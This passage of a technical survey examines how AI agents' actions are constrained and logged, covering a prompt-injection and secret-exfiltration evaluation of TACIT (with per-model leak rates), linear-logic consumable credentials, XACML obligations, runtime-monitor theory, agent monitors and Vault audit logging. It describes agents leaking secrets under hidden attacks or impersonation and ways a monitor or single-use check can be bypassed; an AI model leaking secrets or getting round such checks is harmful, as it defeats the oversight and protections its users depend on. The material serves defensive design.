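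To test the system, Odersky and colleagues gave an agent a software project with a folder of secrets. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 attacks hidden in the project's files, which makes 120 trials, and added 11 tasks in which the user asked for the secrets outright or impersonated someone with authority. Each of two models went through all 131 trials twice, once in classified mode, with the secrets wrapped, and once without the wrapper. These are the percentages of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output:

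| Model | Trials | Classified mode | Without the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 with hidden attacks | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 malicious requests | 100% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | all 131 | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 with hidden attacks | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 malicious requests | 100% | 27.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | all 131 | 100% | 91.6% |

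Most of the difference comes from the 11 malicious requests. Without the wrapper, Claude leaked secrets in 2 of them and MiniMax in 8. The perfect scores are expected because the check does not depend on the model behaving well, but they come from one project and one set of attacks. When Odersky and colleagues ran TACIT on AgentDojo, an existing collection of attacks on agents, one attack succeeded. The system also doesn't cover leaks through timing or the actions of outside programs that the agent is allowed to start.

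Writing checked code cost the agents little. Odersky and colleagues compared it with ordinary tool calls on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, and on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software faults to repair. The scores are percentages of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | Model | Tool calls | TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | gpt-oss-120b | 43.8 | 45.2 |
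| τ²-bench, airline | MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4 | 61.0 |
| τ²-bench, airline | DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8 | 58.6 |
| τ²-bench, retail | gpt-oss-120b | 53.3 | 57.0 |
| τ²-bench, retail | MiniMax M2.5 | 75.1 | 77.5 |
| τ²-bench, retail | DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| SWE-bench Lite | MiniMax M2.5 | 43.3 | 41.7 |

These experiments test whether information leaks and whether agents can still do their work. They do not test single use or logging. A capability in TACIT expires with its block, but the agent can use it any number of times inside the block. If a payment capability followed the same pattern, the agent could pay Bob twice before the block ended. It could also write a new program in its next turn, open a new block, and pay him again. To prevent two payments in one block, the capability would need an affine type as well as a scope. Paying again from a new program is the repeated request that Xu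 and colleagues describe, and no check on a single program can catch it.

### ETAS: single-shot resumptions and a trace

*ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a language for writing the software around agents, with effect handlers that cannot cause the fault in Links. Resumptions are single-shot, meaning that the compiler rejects a handler unless every path through it either resumes the continuation once or finishes without resuming it. A handler therefore cannot replay a transfer, but it can still abandon a continuation that was about to log one, so the rule guarantees only "at most once".

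ETAS keeps records in a trace, a list that the runtime only adds to. The trace marks operations as requested by the program, intercepted by a handler, carried out by the outside system, or refused by the runtime. If a programmer runs the agent in rehearsal mode, with a handler that intercepts the payment, the request still appears in the trace. The programmer doesn't have to write any logging code.

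A programmer can also state rules about the order of requests. The compiler checks these rules in advance where it can, and the runtime checks the rest. In the main example, a program may change files only after it has requested approval, but one request permits any number of changes. Applied to payments, the rule would ensure that the program asked the user before paying Bob 500 dollars, but not that it paid him only once. ETAS leaves the outside system to check whether the user's consent covers the particular action.

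### What the compiler cannot see

A compiler with these types can prove that no path through the enforcement point's checked code uses the same credential value twice, and that no path that runs to its end skips the call to `log`. The second proof requires a language that either has no exceptions or tracks them. Both proofs depend on the compiler being correct and on any unchecked library code behaving as its types specify.

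The proofs cover the steps that the language defines, such as calling a function, taking a branch or raising an exception. If an operator kills the process or the power fails, no handler or destructor runs. The Austral essay therefore states the guarantee of linear types only for programs that terminate normally. In the formal model of ETAS, the outside system carries out an operation and the trace gains its entry in a single step, so a crash cannot occur between the two. On a real machine, a crash can occur there, and the dead process cannot log the receipt, although it also cannot use the credential again.

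The restart is also a problem for single use. Suppose the enforcement point reads the credential from disk, pays Bob, and crashes before it marks the credential as spent. A new process then reads the same string from disk, gets a new value of type `Credential`, and pays Bob again. The compiler accepts this code because each run uses its `Credential` value exactly once.

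## Consumable credentials in distributed access control

Someone outside the programs that use a credential has to count its uses, or a restarted program or a program on another machine could use it again. Bowers, Bauer and colleagues (2007), in *Consumable Credentials in Logic-Based Access-Control Systems*, designed such a count for credentials that are digitally signed statements, which anyone can copy. They also wanted to keep a credential from being used up when its holder gets nothing in return.

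### Authorization by proof

In an example from *Proof Theory for Authorization Logic* (Garg, 2009), an employee may read a government dataset because she works on a certain team and has a security clearance. An access-control list can record that she may read the data, but not why, so if she loses her clearance, an administrator has to remember to remove her. A rule such as "anyone on the team with a clearance may read the data" avoids this, because her access ends with her clearance.

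In proof-carrying authorization, the requester has to prove that the rules permit the request. It collects signed statements, such as "the bank says this customer may spend from this account", arranges them into a formal proof, and sends the proof to the enforcement point. The enforcement point checks the signatures and each step of the reasoning. Finding a proof may take a long search, but checking one is mechanical, so the enforcement point doesn't have to trust the requester. This suits AI agents because the software around an unreliable model can assemble the proof, and a faulty proof will fail the check. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) builds on this division of work in a design for controlling high-risk actions by AI systems.

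Garg points out that a system can also log the proof as evidence of why it allowed access. For the transfer to Bob, the log would contain the user's signed approval and the rule that made it sufficient.

### Premises that a proof uses up

In ordinary logic, a statement that is true stays true, and a proof may use it any number of times. That is wrong for a cheque, which the payee must not cash twice. Garg, Bauer and colleagues (2006), in *A Linear Logic of Authorization and Knowledge*, therefore base their authorization logic on linear logic, from which the linear types of programming languages also come. Let A stand for "the user approves paying Bob 500 dollars" and T for "the enforcement point may make one such transfer":

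```
1. A ⊸ T    the policy, reusable
2. A        the approval, single-use
3. T        from 1 and 2; this uses up line 2
4. T        from 1 and 2 again: not allowed
```

The symbol ⊸ means that one A can be exchanged for one T. Line 4 would be valid in ordinary logic, because the approval on line 2 would still be available.

Bowers and colleagues write the assumptions in two groups, with the reusable ones before a semicolon and the single-use ones after it. The symbol ⊢ means "proves", and T ⊗ T means two transfers, each with its own premises:

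```
A ⊸ T ; A     ⊢  T          has a proof
A ⊸ T ; A     ⊢  T ⊗ T      has no proof
A ⊸ T, A ;    ⊢  T ⊗ T      has a proof
```

The second line cannot be proved, because a proof would have to divide the single-use statements between the two transfers, and each transfer needs an A but there is only one. In the third line, the approval is in the reusable group by mistake. A rule called "copy" lets a proof copy a reusable statement as many times as it needs, so Bob can be paid twice.

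Linear logic also requires a proof to use all its single-use assumptions. Affine logic, which lets a proof discard them, would prevent overspending just as well, but Bowers and colleagues did not want credentials to disappear silently during a proof. The requirement doesn't force anyone to spend an approval, because the requester can leave it out of the proof.

A designer can also use the logic to prove that a policy is sound. In Garg and colleagues' model of a bank, cashing a cheque consumes the cheque and the statements of both customers' balances, and produces statements of their two new balances. They prove that no sequence of transactions in the model changes the total money in the accounts.

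### When the credential becomes spent

A program that checks a proof can verify that the proof uses the approval only once, but it cannot detect whether the agent has used a copy in another proof on another machine. To prevent such reuse, the designers had to choose when the approval counts as used everywhere.

They rejected two obvious choices for when a credential should be used up. If it were used up whenever the search for a proof tried it, the search would exhaust most credentials on dead ends. If it were used up when the enforcement point checked the proof, the proof's validity would depend on when someone examined it, so nobody could determine validity from the proof alone. They also considered issuing the credential only when it was needed, but then the requester could not work out beforehand whether it had everything required for a proof.

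Instead, they put a separate step, called ratification, between finding the proof and checking it. Every single-use credential names a ratifier, a server that counts its uses. The transfer to Bob would run as follows:

1. The user signs the approval, which names its ratifier.
2. The agent's software requests the transfer. The enforcement point replies with the statement to prove, including a nonce, a value that it generates for this request only.
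3. The software gathers the signed statements and constructs the proof. The approval is still unspent.
4. The software sends the proof and the credentials to the ratifier, which checks the proof and looks up whether the approval has a use left.
5. If it has, the ratifier records the use and signs a ratification credential that identifies the approval, the proof and the statement with its nonce. The approval is now spent.
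6. The software sends everything to the enforcement point, which accepts the approval as a premise only with a matching ratification. It checks the proof and makes the transfer.

The ratification credential can also be copied, but a copy is valid only for the same proof and request. The enforcement point must record which nonces it has accepted so that the same proof cannot work twice. In a payment example by Bowers and colleagues, the bank records the nonce so that a shop cannot cash one proof twice. Single use therefore depends on two durable records, the ratifier's count and the enforcement point's list of accepted nonces. If an operator restores the enforcement point from a backup in which the nonce is still open, the software can submit the ratified proof again. Bob then gets 1,000 dollars, although the ratifier's count is correct.

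The ratifier needs to remember a credential only until somebody uses it or it expires. It could keep a list of unused credentials, delete each one on use, and refuse anything not on the list. Losing the list would block legitimate payments but would not let a credential authorize a second payment. Restoring an old copy would be worse, because used credentials would reappear on it. Expiry times keep the list short. DeYoung, Garg and Pfenning, in *An Authorization Logic with Explicit Time*, extend the logic to permissions that work once within a stated period.

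### A failure during ratification

Some requests consume several credentials. Garg and colleagues describe a student who registers for a course. The policy consumes one certificate for the number of free seats and another for the student's remaining credits, and replaces both with certificates for lower numbers once registration succeeds. If the system consumes both and then finds that the student has no free time slot, it never issues the replacements, so nobody can register for that course any more and the student cannot register for any other.

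The transfer to Bob would have the same problem if it needed both the user's approval and 500 dollars from a department's budget, with a different ratifier for each. If the approval's ratifier recorded the approval as used just before the budget's ratifier crashed, the approval would be used up without the payment being made.

Bowers and colleagues require that either all the ratifiers record the use or none does. They achieve this with a contract-signing protocol, which researchers developed for parties who each refuse to sign first. The ratifiers exchange promises before they exchange signatures. A promise does not count as a ratification, but a trusted third party can turn it into one. If the budget's ratifier crashes, the outcome depends on how far the exchange has got:

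- If the budget's ratifier has not yet made a promise, the approval's ratifier asks the third party to abort. Neither credential is spent.
- If the approval's ratifier already has the promise it needs, it takes it to the third party, which converts it into a signature. Both credentials are spent and the proof is ratified. When the budget's ratifier restarts, it has to learn this and record the use, or it will offer the same 500 dollars again.

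The requester must not act as the third party, because it could then cheat and gain unlimited use of a credential. Bowers and colleagues suggest giving the role to the enforcement point, or to the ratifiers jointly if most of them are honest.

### A flaw in the signing protocol

For their prototype, they chose Garay and MacKenzie's 1999 protocol and wrote that it keeps ratification all-or-nothing however many ratifiers fail or misbehave, as long as the third party does neither. Chadha, Kremer and Scedrov had already found otherwise in *Formal analysis of multi-party contract signing* (2005), using a program that explores a protocol's possible runs. Three dishonest signers out of four could obtain the fourth's signature and leave the fourth without a contract. Even two dishonest signers could leave one honest signer with nothing while the other honest signer received everything.

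Among ratifiers, this failure would break the single-use guarantee. A ratifier records a use only if the protocol succeeds, so an honest ratifier left without a contract would still count its credential as unused, even though it had already released its signature.

Bowers and colleagues cite a 2004 version of this analysis, but for a different, less serious weakness. Chadha and colleagues proposed a repair, and *Resolve-Impossibility for a Contract-Signing Protocol* (Mukhamedov and Ryan, 2006) gives an impossibility result on the protocol. The flaw matters less for small proofs. Chadha and colleagues found no unfairness with three signers, and Bowers and colleagues expect a typical proof to need at most two single-use credentials. An engineer who needs four or more ratifiers could start from another protocol, by Baum-Waidner and Waidner, in which the same analysis found no errors.

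### A failure after ratification

The requester may still not get what it asked for after the ratifier has recorded the use. The reply may get lost, the agent's software may crash, or the enforcement point may reject a valid proof. In the payment example, Alice buys goods for 100 dollars. Her bank's ratifier takes the money from her account when it ratifies and passes it to a clearing house. If her phone then died before she could give the shop the proof, her account would be 100 dollars lower and she would not have the goods.

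Bowers and colleagues compare a request that fails at this stage to a baseball game called off for rain, where ticket holders expect their money back. Any compensation has to come from outside the logic. A policy can make such failures rarer by requiring, as a further premise, a signed promise from the enforcement point that the resource is available and that a valid proof will get it. If the promise is itself single-use and the enforcement point cannot give it, ratification fails and no credentials are consumed. The enforcement point can still crash after promising, in which case the requester can show the ratified proof to an arbiter.

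Some losses are avoidable. If the ratifier's reply was the only message lost, the ratifier could resend the same ratification credential, since it is valid for only one proof and one nonce. The nonce would then work like an idempotency key, if the enforcement point recognized the repeat.

Like the cash machine in the Princeton example, the ratifier has to record first or act first. It records the use before it releases its signature, so a crash between the two steps blocks a legitimate payment. If it released the signature first, a crash could leave the approval usable a second time. For the transfer to Bob, recording first is clearly better, because after a lost use the user only has to approve again, while a second use costs 500 dollars. However, a replacement approval is safe only if somebody has established that the first transfer did not go out.

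### The prototype and its costs

Bowers and colleagues built the prototype for Grey, a system at Carnegie Mellon University in which people open office doors with their smartphones. When they wrote, they were installing Grey on two floors of a new building and planned to give phones to about 100 residents. They wanted to let a professor who was out of town authorize a student to open her office once, to borrow a book. Before the prototype, Grey could not prevent the student from reusing the permission.

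Each ratifier took about 50 milliseconds to check a proof with five reusable and five single-use credentials, plus 45 milliseconds for the signatures, on 2.8 GHz Pentium 4 computers. Contract signing took longer. With n ratifiers, the number of messages grows as n³ and the number of rounds as n², and each message includes a cryptographic proof that its contents are correct. Bowers and colleagues plotted the total time for two to five ratifiers on a scale that ends at two seconds. The door and payment examples each need only one ratifier, so they don't need contract signing.

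These times are for runs in which nobody had to call the third party. The prototype was written mostly in Java, and the authors expected faster code to shorten them.

### Single use without a server

If the ratifier is offline, nobody can use the credentials it counts. *Offline Count-Limited Certificates* (Sarmenta, van Dijk et al., 2008) explains why software on the holder's own machine cannot replace the ratifier. The holder can copy the hard disk, use the certificate with one party, and then restore the disk, which leaves the machine identical to one that never used the certificate. The holder can then use the certificate again with another party who has no network connection.

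The solution is a small tamper-resistant chip with a counter that only goes up. For every use, the chip raises the counter and signs a record with the new number. The certificate states the counter's value at the time of issue, and the holder has to present every signed record since then. Omitting an earlier use would leave a gap in the numbers, which the second party can detect without contacting anyone.

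This makes a complete log a condition of using the credential, which neither a kernel nor a compiler did. But the chip signs its record before the other party accepts the certificate, so the log contains records of intent but not of outcomes.

### Who must be available and honest

The online design divides the trust among several parties:

| Party | If it is unavailable | If it is dishonest or loses its state |
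|---|---|---|
| Ratifier | nobody can use the credentials it counts | it can approve extra uses or refuse valid ones |
| Enforcement point | no transfer, and a ratified proof may go to waste | it can accept a proof twice or withhold the transfer |
| Third party, with several ratifiers | an interrupted ratification stays unresolved | some ratifiers may record a use while others do not |
| Agent's software | a ratified proof may never arrive | it can waste an approval but cannot gain a second use |

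The ratifier counts how often the approval supported a valid proof. It doesn't observe the payment service, so its count is the same whether or not Bob received his 500 dollars. An engineer can treat the ratifier's entry as a good record of intent, since a signed proof accompanies it, but the protocol doesn't require anyone to record the outcome.

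## Obligations in access-control policies: XACML and the theory of enforcement

Bowers and colleagues' protocol imposes no duty to record the outcome, but an access-control policy can add one by attaching it to the permission. XACML, the OASIS standard that divides access control between a decision point and an enforcement point, has a format for attaching such duties.

### How a decision carries an obligation

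Suppose a bank's policy permits the transfer to Bob and obliges the enforcement point to write an audit record. The policy's author attaches this obligation to a rule and specifies whether it applies when the rule permits or denies a request. When the agent requests the transfer, the enforcement point queries the decision point, which returns "Permit" and the obligation. In the OASIS model, the enforcement point fulfils the obligation before releasing the transfer, so the record is an intent record.

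XACML doesn't define any specific obligations. An obligation like "write an audit record" is an identifier with some values attached, such as the amount and the payee, and the policy's author and the enforcement point's developer have to agree on what it means. An enforcement point that doesn't recognize the identifier has to refuse access. Policy authors can also attach advice, which an enforcement point may ignore.

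An obligation can get lost before it reaches the enforcement point. The decision point returns only the obligations of rules that it evaluated and that agree with the final decision. Suppose one rule permits transfers under 1,000 dollars, and another permits transfers to known payees but requires a record. The transfer to Bob satisfies both. If one permission is enough, the decision point may stop after the first rule and return "Permit" without an obligation. The transfer then goes through without a record, although no component has failed. Where such variation is unacceptable, OASIS recommends a rule-combining method that always gives the same result. The policy author can also attach the obligation to the whole policy, so that every permission carries it.

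### When the enforcement point cannot write the record

OASIS defines three types of enforcement point, which differ in what they do when something goes wrong. If the log is down, the standard's wording leads to these results:

| Type | Decision is "Permit, and log it" | Decision is "Deny, and log it" |
|---|---|---|
| Base | refuses the transfer | unclear |
| Deny-biased | refuses the transfer | refuses the transfer |
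| Permit-biased | allows the transfer | allows the transfer, read literally |

The right-hand column follows the standard's odd wording that base and permit-biased enforcement points "shall deny access only if" they can discharge the obligations that come with the denial. Read literally, this wording would make a permit-biased enforcement point with a broken log allow a payment that the policy had forbidden. Elsewhere in the standard, OASIS requires enforcement points to deny access unless they can discharge every obligation, which conflicts with that reading. An operator who wants every transfer logged should choose the deny-biased type.

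*XACML 3.0 Obligations* (Margheri, Duan and Lockhart, 2012), a thread on the XACML users' mailing list, begins with a question about this gap. Lockhart answered that an enforcement point must not permit access if it cannot comply with an obligation, but that the decision remains "Permit" and the decision point receives no notice of the refusal. A log kept at the decision point could therefore show a permission for a transfer that never went out.

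Duan objected that the rule is too strict. If a policy requires an e-mail whenever somebody gets access, a broken mail server locks everyone out, even if nobody much needs the e-mail. A committee member replied that the policy's author decides what counts as sending it, and offered four possible meanings. Applied to an audit record, they are:

- The log service has received the record and returned a signed acknowledgement.
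- The enforcement point has sent the record.
- The enforcement point has put the record in a queue.
- The enforcement point has saved its intention to send the record on replicated storage, and a process that survives crashes will deliver it.

According to the reply, sending and queueing differ little in practice, and few organizations choose the signed acknowledgement or the replicated storage. This is unfortunate for the transfer to Bob, because a record that the enforcement point has only sent or queued can be lost in a crash.

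XACML allows access only if the enforcement point "can and will" discharge its obligations. "Will" is a promise, which the enforcement point may break after it grants access. A member of the XACML committee at OASIS conceded that "there is no way to truly know that a future event will occur", yet policies commonly require future events, such as deleting data after a set number of days. OASIS does not specify what should happen if such an obligation fails after access. The committee deliberately specified obligations loosely, since the member thought it a mistake to write detailed standards for technology that people do not yet understand well.

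OASIS's draft *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026) separates the XACML model from the XML data format, and its draft *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (2026) is the XML version of ACAL.

### Duties before, during and after use

XACML decides one request at a time. An attacker could record a "Permit" reply and replay it, and implementers have to add their own protection. Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu's 2004 usage control model, UCON, covers the whole period in which somebody uses a resource. The system can recheck its rules during use and change stored values because of the use. For example, an approval could be made single-use by giving it a counter of remaining uses that drops from one to zero.

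Park and Sandhu's model includes obligations that must be met before use and obligations that must be met throughout it. Other researchers later added obligations that fall due after use. Suppose an agent has access to an account for an afternoon. It has to get an intent record written before the session, keep a connection to the log open during it, and file a closing report when it ends. If the log connection breaks, the system can end the session at once. If the closing report never arrives, the system can only refuse the next session, because this one is already over.

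A single transfer has almost no "during" phase. Once the request has been sent to the bank, there is no session to end, so any obligation still unfulfilled then belongs to the last group.

### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor is a program that watches another program's actions and can intervene. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) compares several theories of which rules a monitor can enforce. Under the usual definition, enforcement must be sound, meaning that every run the monitor outputs obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that the monitor leaves a run essentially unchanged if it already obeys the rule.

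Without transparency, enforcement would be trivial. An enforcement point that blocked every payment would never pay Bob twice or leave a payment unrecorded. Khoury and Hallé prove that a monitor allowed to delete any action can enforce every rule that an empty run obeys.

Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it checks each action as the program attempts it, has no information about later actions, and can only allow the action or stop the program. It enforces a safety property by stopping the program just before the step that would irreversibly violate it, but no step irreversibly violates a liveness property.

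Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker described a more powerful monitor that can insert and suppress actions. It can also hold an action back while the program carries on as if the action had happened, then release it once the whole sequence obeys the rule. This monitor can enforce what they call infinite renewal properties, which are rules that an infinite run obeys exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do. These include all safety properties and some liveness properties.

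Ligatti and his colleagues recognized the limit of this approach. A monitor cannot simulate sending an e-mail and wait for the reply before deciding whether to send it, because the recipient must get the e-mail before replying. Likewise, a monitor cannot hold back a transfer until it knows the result, because the payment service must receive the transfer before confirming it.

David Basin and his colleagues separated the actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The passing of time is an example of the second group. Khoury and Hallé go further and distinguish four kinds of action:

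| Kind of action | Monitor can add it | Monitor can block it | In the transfer to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | yes | yes | an entry in the audit log |
| Insertable | yes | no | a delay before the transfer |
| Suppressible | no | yes | the agent's request to pay Bob |
| Observable | no | no | a second passing on the clock |

The request to pay Bob is in the third row because the enforcement point can refuse it but has no business paying Bob unasked.

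The earlier results are special cases of this scheme. If every action is suppressible, the monitor can enforce exactly the safety properties, as Schneider found. If every action is controllable, it can enforce the infinite renewal properties and a few exceptional rules. If it can only observe, it can enforce only a rule that no run could break. Giving a monitor control over one more action never reduces what it can enforce.

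### Three rules for the transfer

Let I stand for the intent record, T for the transfer, O for the outcome record and s for one second passing. Here are four possible runs:

```
I  T  s  O                    obeys all three rules
T  s  O                       has no intent record
I  T                          ends without an outcome record
I  T  s  s  s  s  s  s  O     records the outcome after six seconds
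```

**"No transfer without an intent record"** is a safety property, and the monitor can enforce it by refusing any transfer that has no intent record before it. It could also write the missing record and then allow the transfer. In Khoury and Hallé's example of the same repair, a program tries to write to a file it has not opened, and the monitor opens the file first. If the log is down, the monitor must refuse the transfer. HashiCorp's Vault, a server for storing secrets, likewise refuses requests it cannot log. If the agent can reach the bank without going through the monitor, the monitor can at best observe the transfer.

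A monitor cannot enforce the rule **"every transfer is eventually recorded"** by refusing actions. After I and T, it has no forbidden action to block, and stopping the program would produce the third run, in which the record never comes. It could refuse every transfer, but it would then also block runs that were going to obey the rule, which violates transparency. It also cannot delay the transfer until the outcome record exists, because that record reports the bank's answer to the transfer.

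So the monitor has to write the record itself. Khoury and Hallé examine a monitor that must accept every action immediately and can only add other actions afterwards. Roughly, it can enforce a rule if adding a finite number of actions can always make the run comply. For the transfer to Bob, adding one log entry is enough.

**"Every transfer is recorded within five seconds."** The deadline makes this a safety property too, but refusal isn't enough to enforce it. Schneider's result that refusal suffices for safety properties assumes that the monitor can block every action. In the fourth run, the step that breaks the rule is the passing of a second, which the monitor can't prevent by stopping the agent. The monitor therefore has to add the record before the time is up.

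If a log entry is due within five seconds and the bank takes eight to answer, the monitor can truthfully record only "outcome unknown" at the deadline and complete the entry three seconds later. Whoever writes the rule should decide beforehand whether such an entry satisfies it. If it doesn't, compliance depends on how quickly the bank answers, and no monitor on the agent's side can guarantee it.

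### Turning the duty into a precondition

Refusal works only before the transfer, so an engineer can try to move as much of the logging duty as possible to before it. The simplest step is to write the intent record. The enforcement point could also reserve log space for the outcome, or hand the job of recording it to a process that survives crashes, as in the fourth meaning on the XACML mailing list. It then refuses to pay Bob until these preparations are complete.

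The intent record could also contain the sentence "outcome unknown unless a later entry states it". The log would then hold a true statement about the transfer from the start, even if the enforcement point crashed just after sending the money. The enforcement point would not need a timer to record an unknown outcome, because it would have done so before the five seconds began.

The bank's answer cannot be recorded before the transfer. "Record the transfer and its result" therefore splits into a precondition, which the enforcement point can enforce by refusing the transfer, and a remaining duty to add the result when it arrives. A designer who calls the whole obligation a precondition has usually left out the duty to record the result.

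### Who performs the remaining duty

One reply is that the monitor can perform the duty itself. François Hublet, David Basin and Srđan Krstić have developed what they call proactive enforcement, in which the monitor can cause actions as well as suppress them. It can act when a deadline is near, without waiting for the program to do something. For example, a proactive monitor would write the outcome record itself once four seconds had passed since the transfer.

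This answers the objection that later duties are unenforceable in principle. But the theory assumes that writing a record succeeds whenever the monitor attempts it, whereas a real log can be full or unreachable, and the monitor itself can crash. If the monitor restarts after a minute and finds an intent record without an outcome, it can query the bank and complete the entry. It can therefore still meet a requirement that every transfer is eventually recorded, but not a requirement that the outcome is recorded within five seconds. A second monitor on another machine could write "no outcome received" in time if it knew of the transfer and could still reach the log.

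Another reply is to accept that some obligations will go unmet and determine who is responsible. Keith Irwin, Ting Yu and William Winsborough proposed a model for this in 2006, in which an obligation names a person, an action and a period for carrying it out. They call a system accountable if each person will have the permissions needed to meet their own obligations as long as everyone else meets theirs. In such a system, an obligation goes unmet only if somebody neglected their own.

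For the transfer, the duty could be "the operator on shift completes every open log entry by 17:00". The operator would need access to the payment service's books. If another employee withdrew that access at noon, it would be unfair to blame the operator for missing the deadline. Irwin and his colleagues' analysis is meant to find such conflicts before they cause a failure. Laws assign duties in a similar way. For example, the EU AI Act requires certain companies to keep logs.

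Assigning the duty to log doesn't recover a missing record, and it works only if somebody can tell that a record is missing. The log therefore needs a record of each intended action, which the system can guarantee by refusing access until that record is written. A person or an organization must also be ultimately responsible for the duty, because an AI agent has nothing to lose by neglecting it.

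### Agent monitors with pending obligations

Several designs from 2026 apply these ideas to agents, although "obligation" means something different in each. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) describes a monitor that keeps a summary of the run so far, including the facts established and the obligations still open. In the paper's example, a shop's agent looks up an order, checks the returns policy, and tries to issue a refund. The summary records that the customer has not shipped the item and that the obligation to verify its receipt before any refund is still open. The monitor therefore blocks the call, and the agent asks for confirmation of the return instead.

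This obligation is a precondition, which the monitor enforces by refusing. Barke and Murali divide the errors that it detects too late into two kinds. The agent can recover from a wrong turn by planning again, but after an action past a point of no return, such as sending an e-mail, the options are to abort, restart or alert a person. Their list of useful rules for agents includes a confirmation token that works only once, taken from existing work, and real-time deadlines, which they regard as a natural extension. The essay is a research agenda, and they report no implementation of the monitor.

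They also point out that the result of a check can depend on how the software turns a run into a list of events. If an agent lends a resource to a sub-agent, the software may log the agent's release of it before the sub-agent starts or after it finishes. A rule against acquiring the resource twice without a release holds in the first log and fails in the second. The five-second rule has the same weakness. If the bank takes three seconds to confirm the transfer and the record follows four seconds after the confirmation, the enforcement point is on time if it logs T at the confirmation, but late if it logs T when it sends the request, because seven seconds have then passed.

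*From Intent to Execution Grant* describes a design with a small working implementation. Here too, every obligation is a precondition, in this case a demand for evidence such as proof of the user's approval. Each piece of evidence is valid, missing, expired, in conflict with other evidence, or unknown, and the system issues a single-use grant for the action only if every required piece is valid.

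The paper tests the implementation on financial transfers. In each of 100 trials, 32 attempts to use the same grant arrived at once, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, one request tried to use a grant while another tried to revoke it, and every trial ended in a permitted state. But the program keeps its grants only in memory, so it has no durable state to prevent reuse after a restart. The paper, written by employees of a security company, does not claim that the program is ready for production or that it ensures a correct outcome at the bank.

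*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) uses "obligation" for a mathematical statement that the agent has to prove before each tool call. Two parties sign a contract in a formal language, and the agent works inside an enforcement point called the Airlock. For each call, the Airlock generates a statement that the call will comply with the contract whatever answer comes back from outside, and it runs the call only if the agent supplies a correct proof.

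In their example, a travel agency's agent arranges a trip for a family with a budget of 2,000 euros. The contract counts money as spent once the agent commits it, without waiting for the charge, and each commitment is an upper limit that includes fees. A lost reply from a hotel therefore cannot make the remaining budget look larger than it is. A contract for the transfer to Bob could similarly count the approval as used as soon as the request is sent. A second request would then break the contract, and the agent could not prove that it complied.

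The contract also contains a later duty. The Airlock holds 300 euros for the agency and pays them out when the agent proves that it has booked three nights and obtained a visa. If 30 days pass first, the Airlock ends the contract and refunds the family by itself, much as a proactive monitor would. Ciliberto and colleagues have formalized the framework in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs, and published the code. The framework so far covers one agent under one contract, and its guarantees assume that the Airlock's software works and that the tools behave as described.

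The Airlock can guarantee the refund because it has held the 300 euros since before the work began. An enforcement point that commits to recording the result of Bob's transfer does not yet have that result, which has to come from the bank.

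## HashiCorp Vault: refusing requests that cannot be logged

An enforcement point can refuse to act until an intent record exists, but it cannot record an outcome before the action. HashiCorp's Vault is a server that stores secrets such as passwords and keys and issues them to programs that prove their identity. Operators can limit how often a credential works. Once they switch on auditing, Vault refuses requests that it cannot log, and it uses refusal for both intent and outcome records.

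### Tokens with a use count

A program that logs in to Vault gets a token, a string that it sends with each later request. According to HashiCorp's *Token authentication*, Vault never changes a token's properties after creating it, except for the number of remaining uses, if one is set, which drops with each request. HashiCorp's *Introduction to tokens* adds that a token with a use limit expires after its last use or at the end of its lifetime, whichever comes first.

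Vault counts every request toward a token's use limit, including lookups of the token itself. In *How to know when token is for one time use*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, a user asks how to tell whether a token works only once. Vault's login response doesn't include the number of uses, and looking it up with the token consumes a use.

The count doesn't limit payments either. Suppose the enforcement point uses a single-use token to fetch the key to the payment service. Vault won't hand over the key again under that token, but the enforcement point now has a key that may work for months, so it could pay Bob twice. To limit payments, either the key would have to work only once, or Vault would have to keep the key and make the transfer itself.

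Vault also uses single-use tokens to deliver secrets through a go-between, a feature that HashiCorp's *Response wrapping* describes. For example, an installation program may have to pass the payment key to the enforcement point without seeing it. The steps, as documented for OpenBao, a fork of Vault, are:

1. The installation program requests the key and asks for a wrapped response with a lifetime of, say, 15 seconds.
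2. The server creates a single-use token with that lifetime and stores the response in the token's private storage area, called a cubbyhole.
3. The server returns the token instead of the key, and the installation program passes it on.
4. The enforcement point exchanges the token for the key.

If a thief exchanges the token first, the enforcement point's attempt fails. This failure can reveal the theft, but a lost reply looks the same because it also leaves the token spent and the enforcement point without a key. In either case, the safe response is to cancel the key and issue a new one.

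### One request through the audit path

Vault writes its audit log to audit devices, each a file, the system log or a network connection. HashiCorp's *Audit logging* states that Vault saves every request and response to at least one enabled device, with a few exceptions such as health checks.

Suppose an engineer writes an extension for Vault that holds the payment key and makes transfers on request. Comments in an older version of Vault's code, published on pkg.go.dev, give the order of logging and acting, and HashiCorp's *broker.go*, a file of Vault's source code, contains the logging rules. The transfer to Bob would run as follows:

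1. The agent's software sends "transfer 500 dollars to Bob" with a single-use token.
2. Vault checks the token and the policy.
3. Vault offers a request entry to every audit device. If no device saves it, Vault refuses the request and Bob gets nothing.
4. The extension makes the transfer.
5. Vault offers a response entry to every device. If no device saves it, Vault returns an error instead of the result.
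6. Vault sends the result.

The request entry is an intent record and the response entry is an outcome record. HashiCorp's *Audit log entry schema* explains that both contain the same request identifier, which lets an auditor pair them.

An operation can therefore take effect even if its outcome is not recorded. HashiCorp's *Audit log telemetry* states that if Vault cannot audit a response, "the original request will fail". The caller gets an error, but if the failure came at step 5, Bob already has his 500 dollars. If the caller assumes that nothing happened and gets a new approval from the user, it will pay him again.

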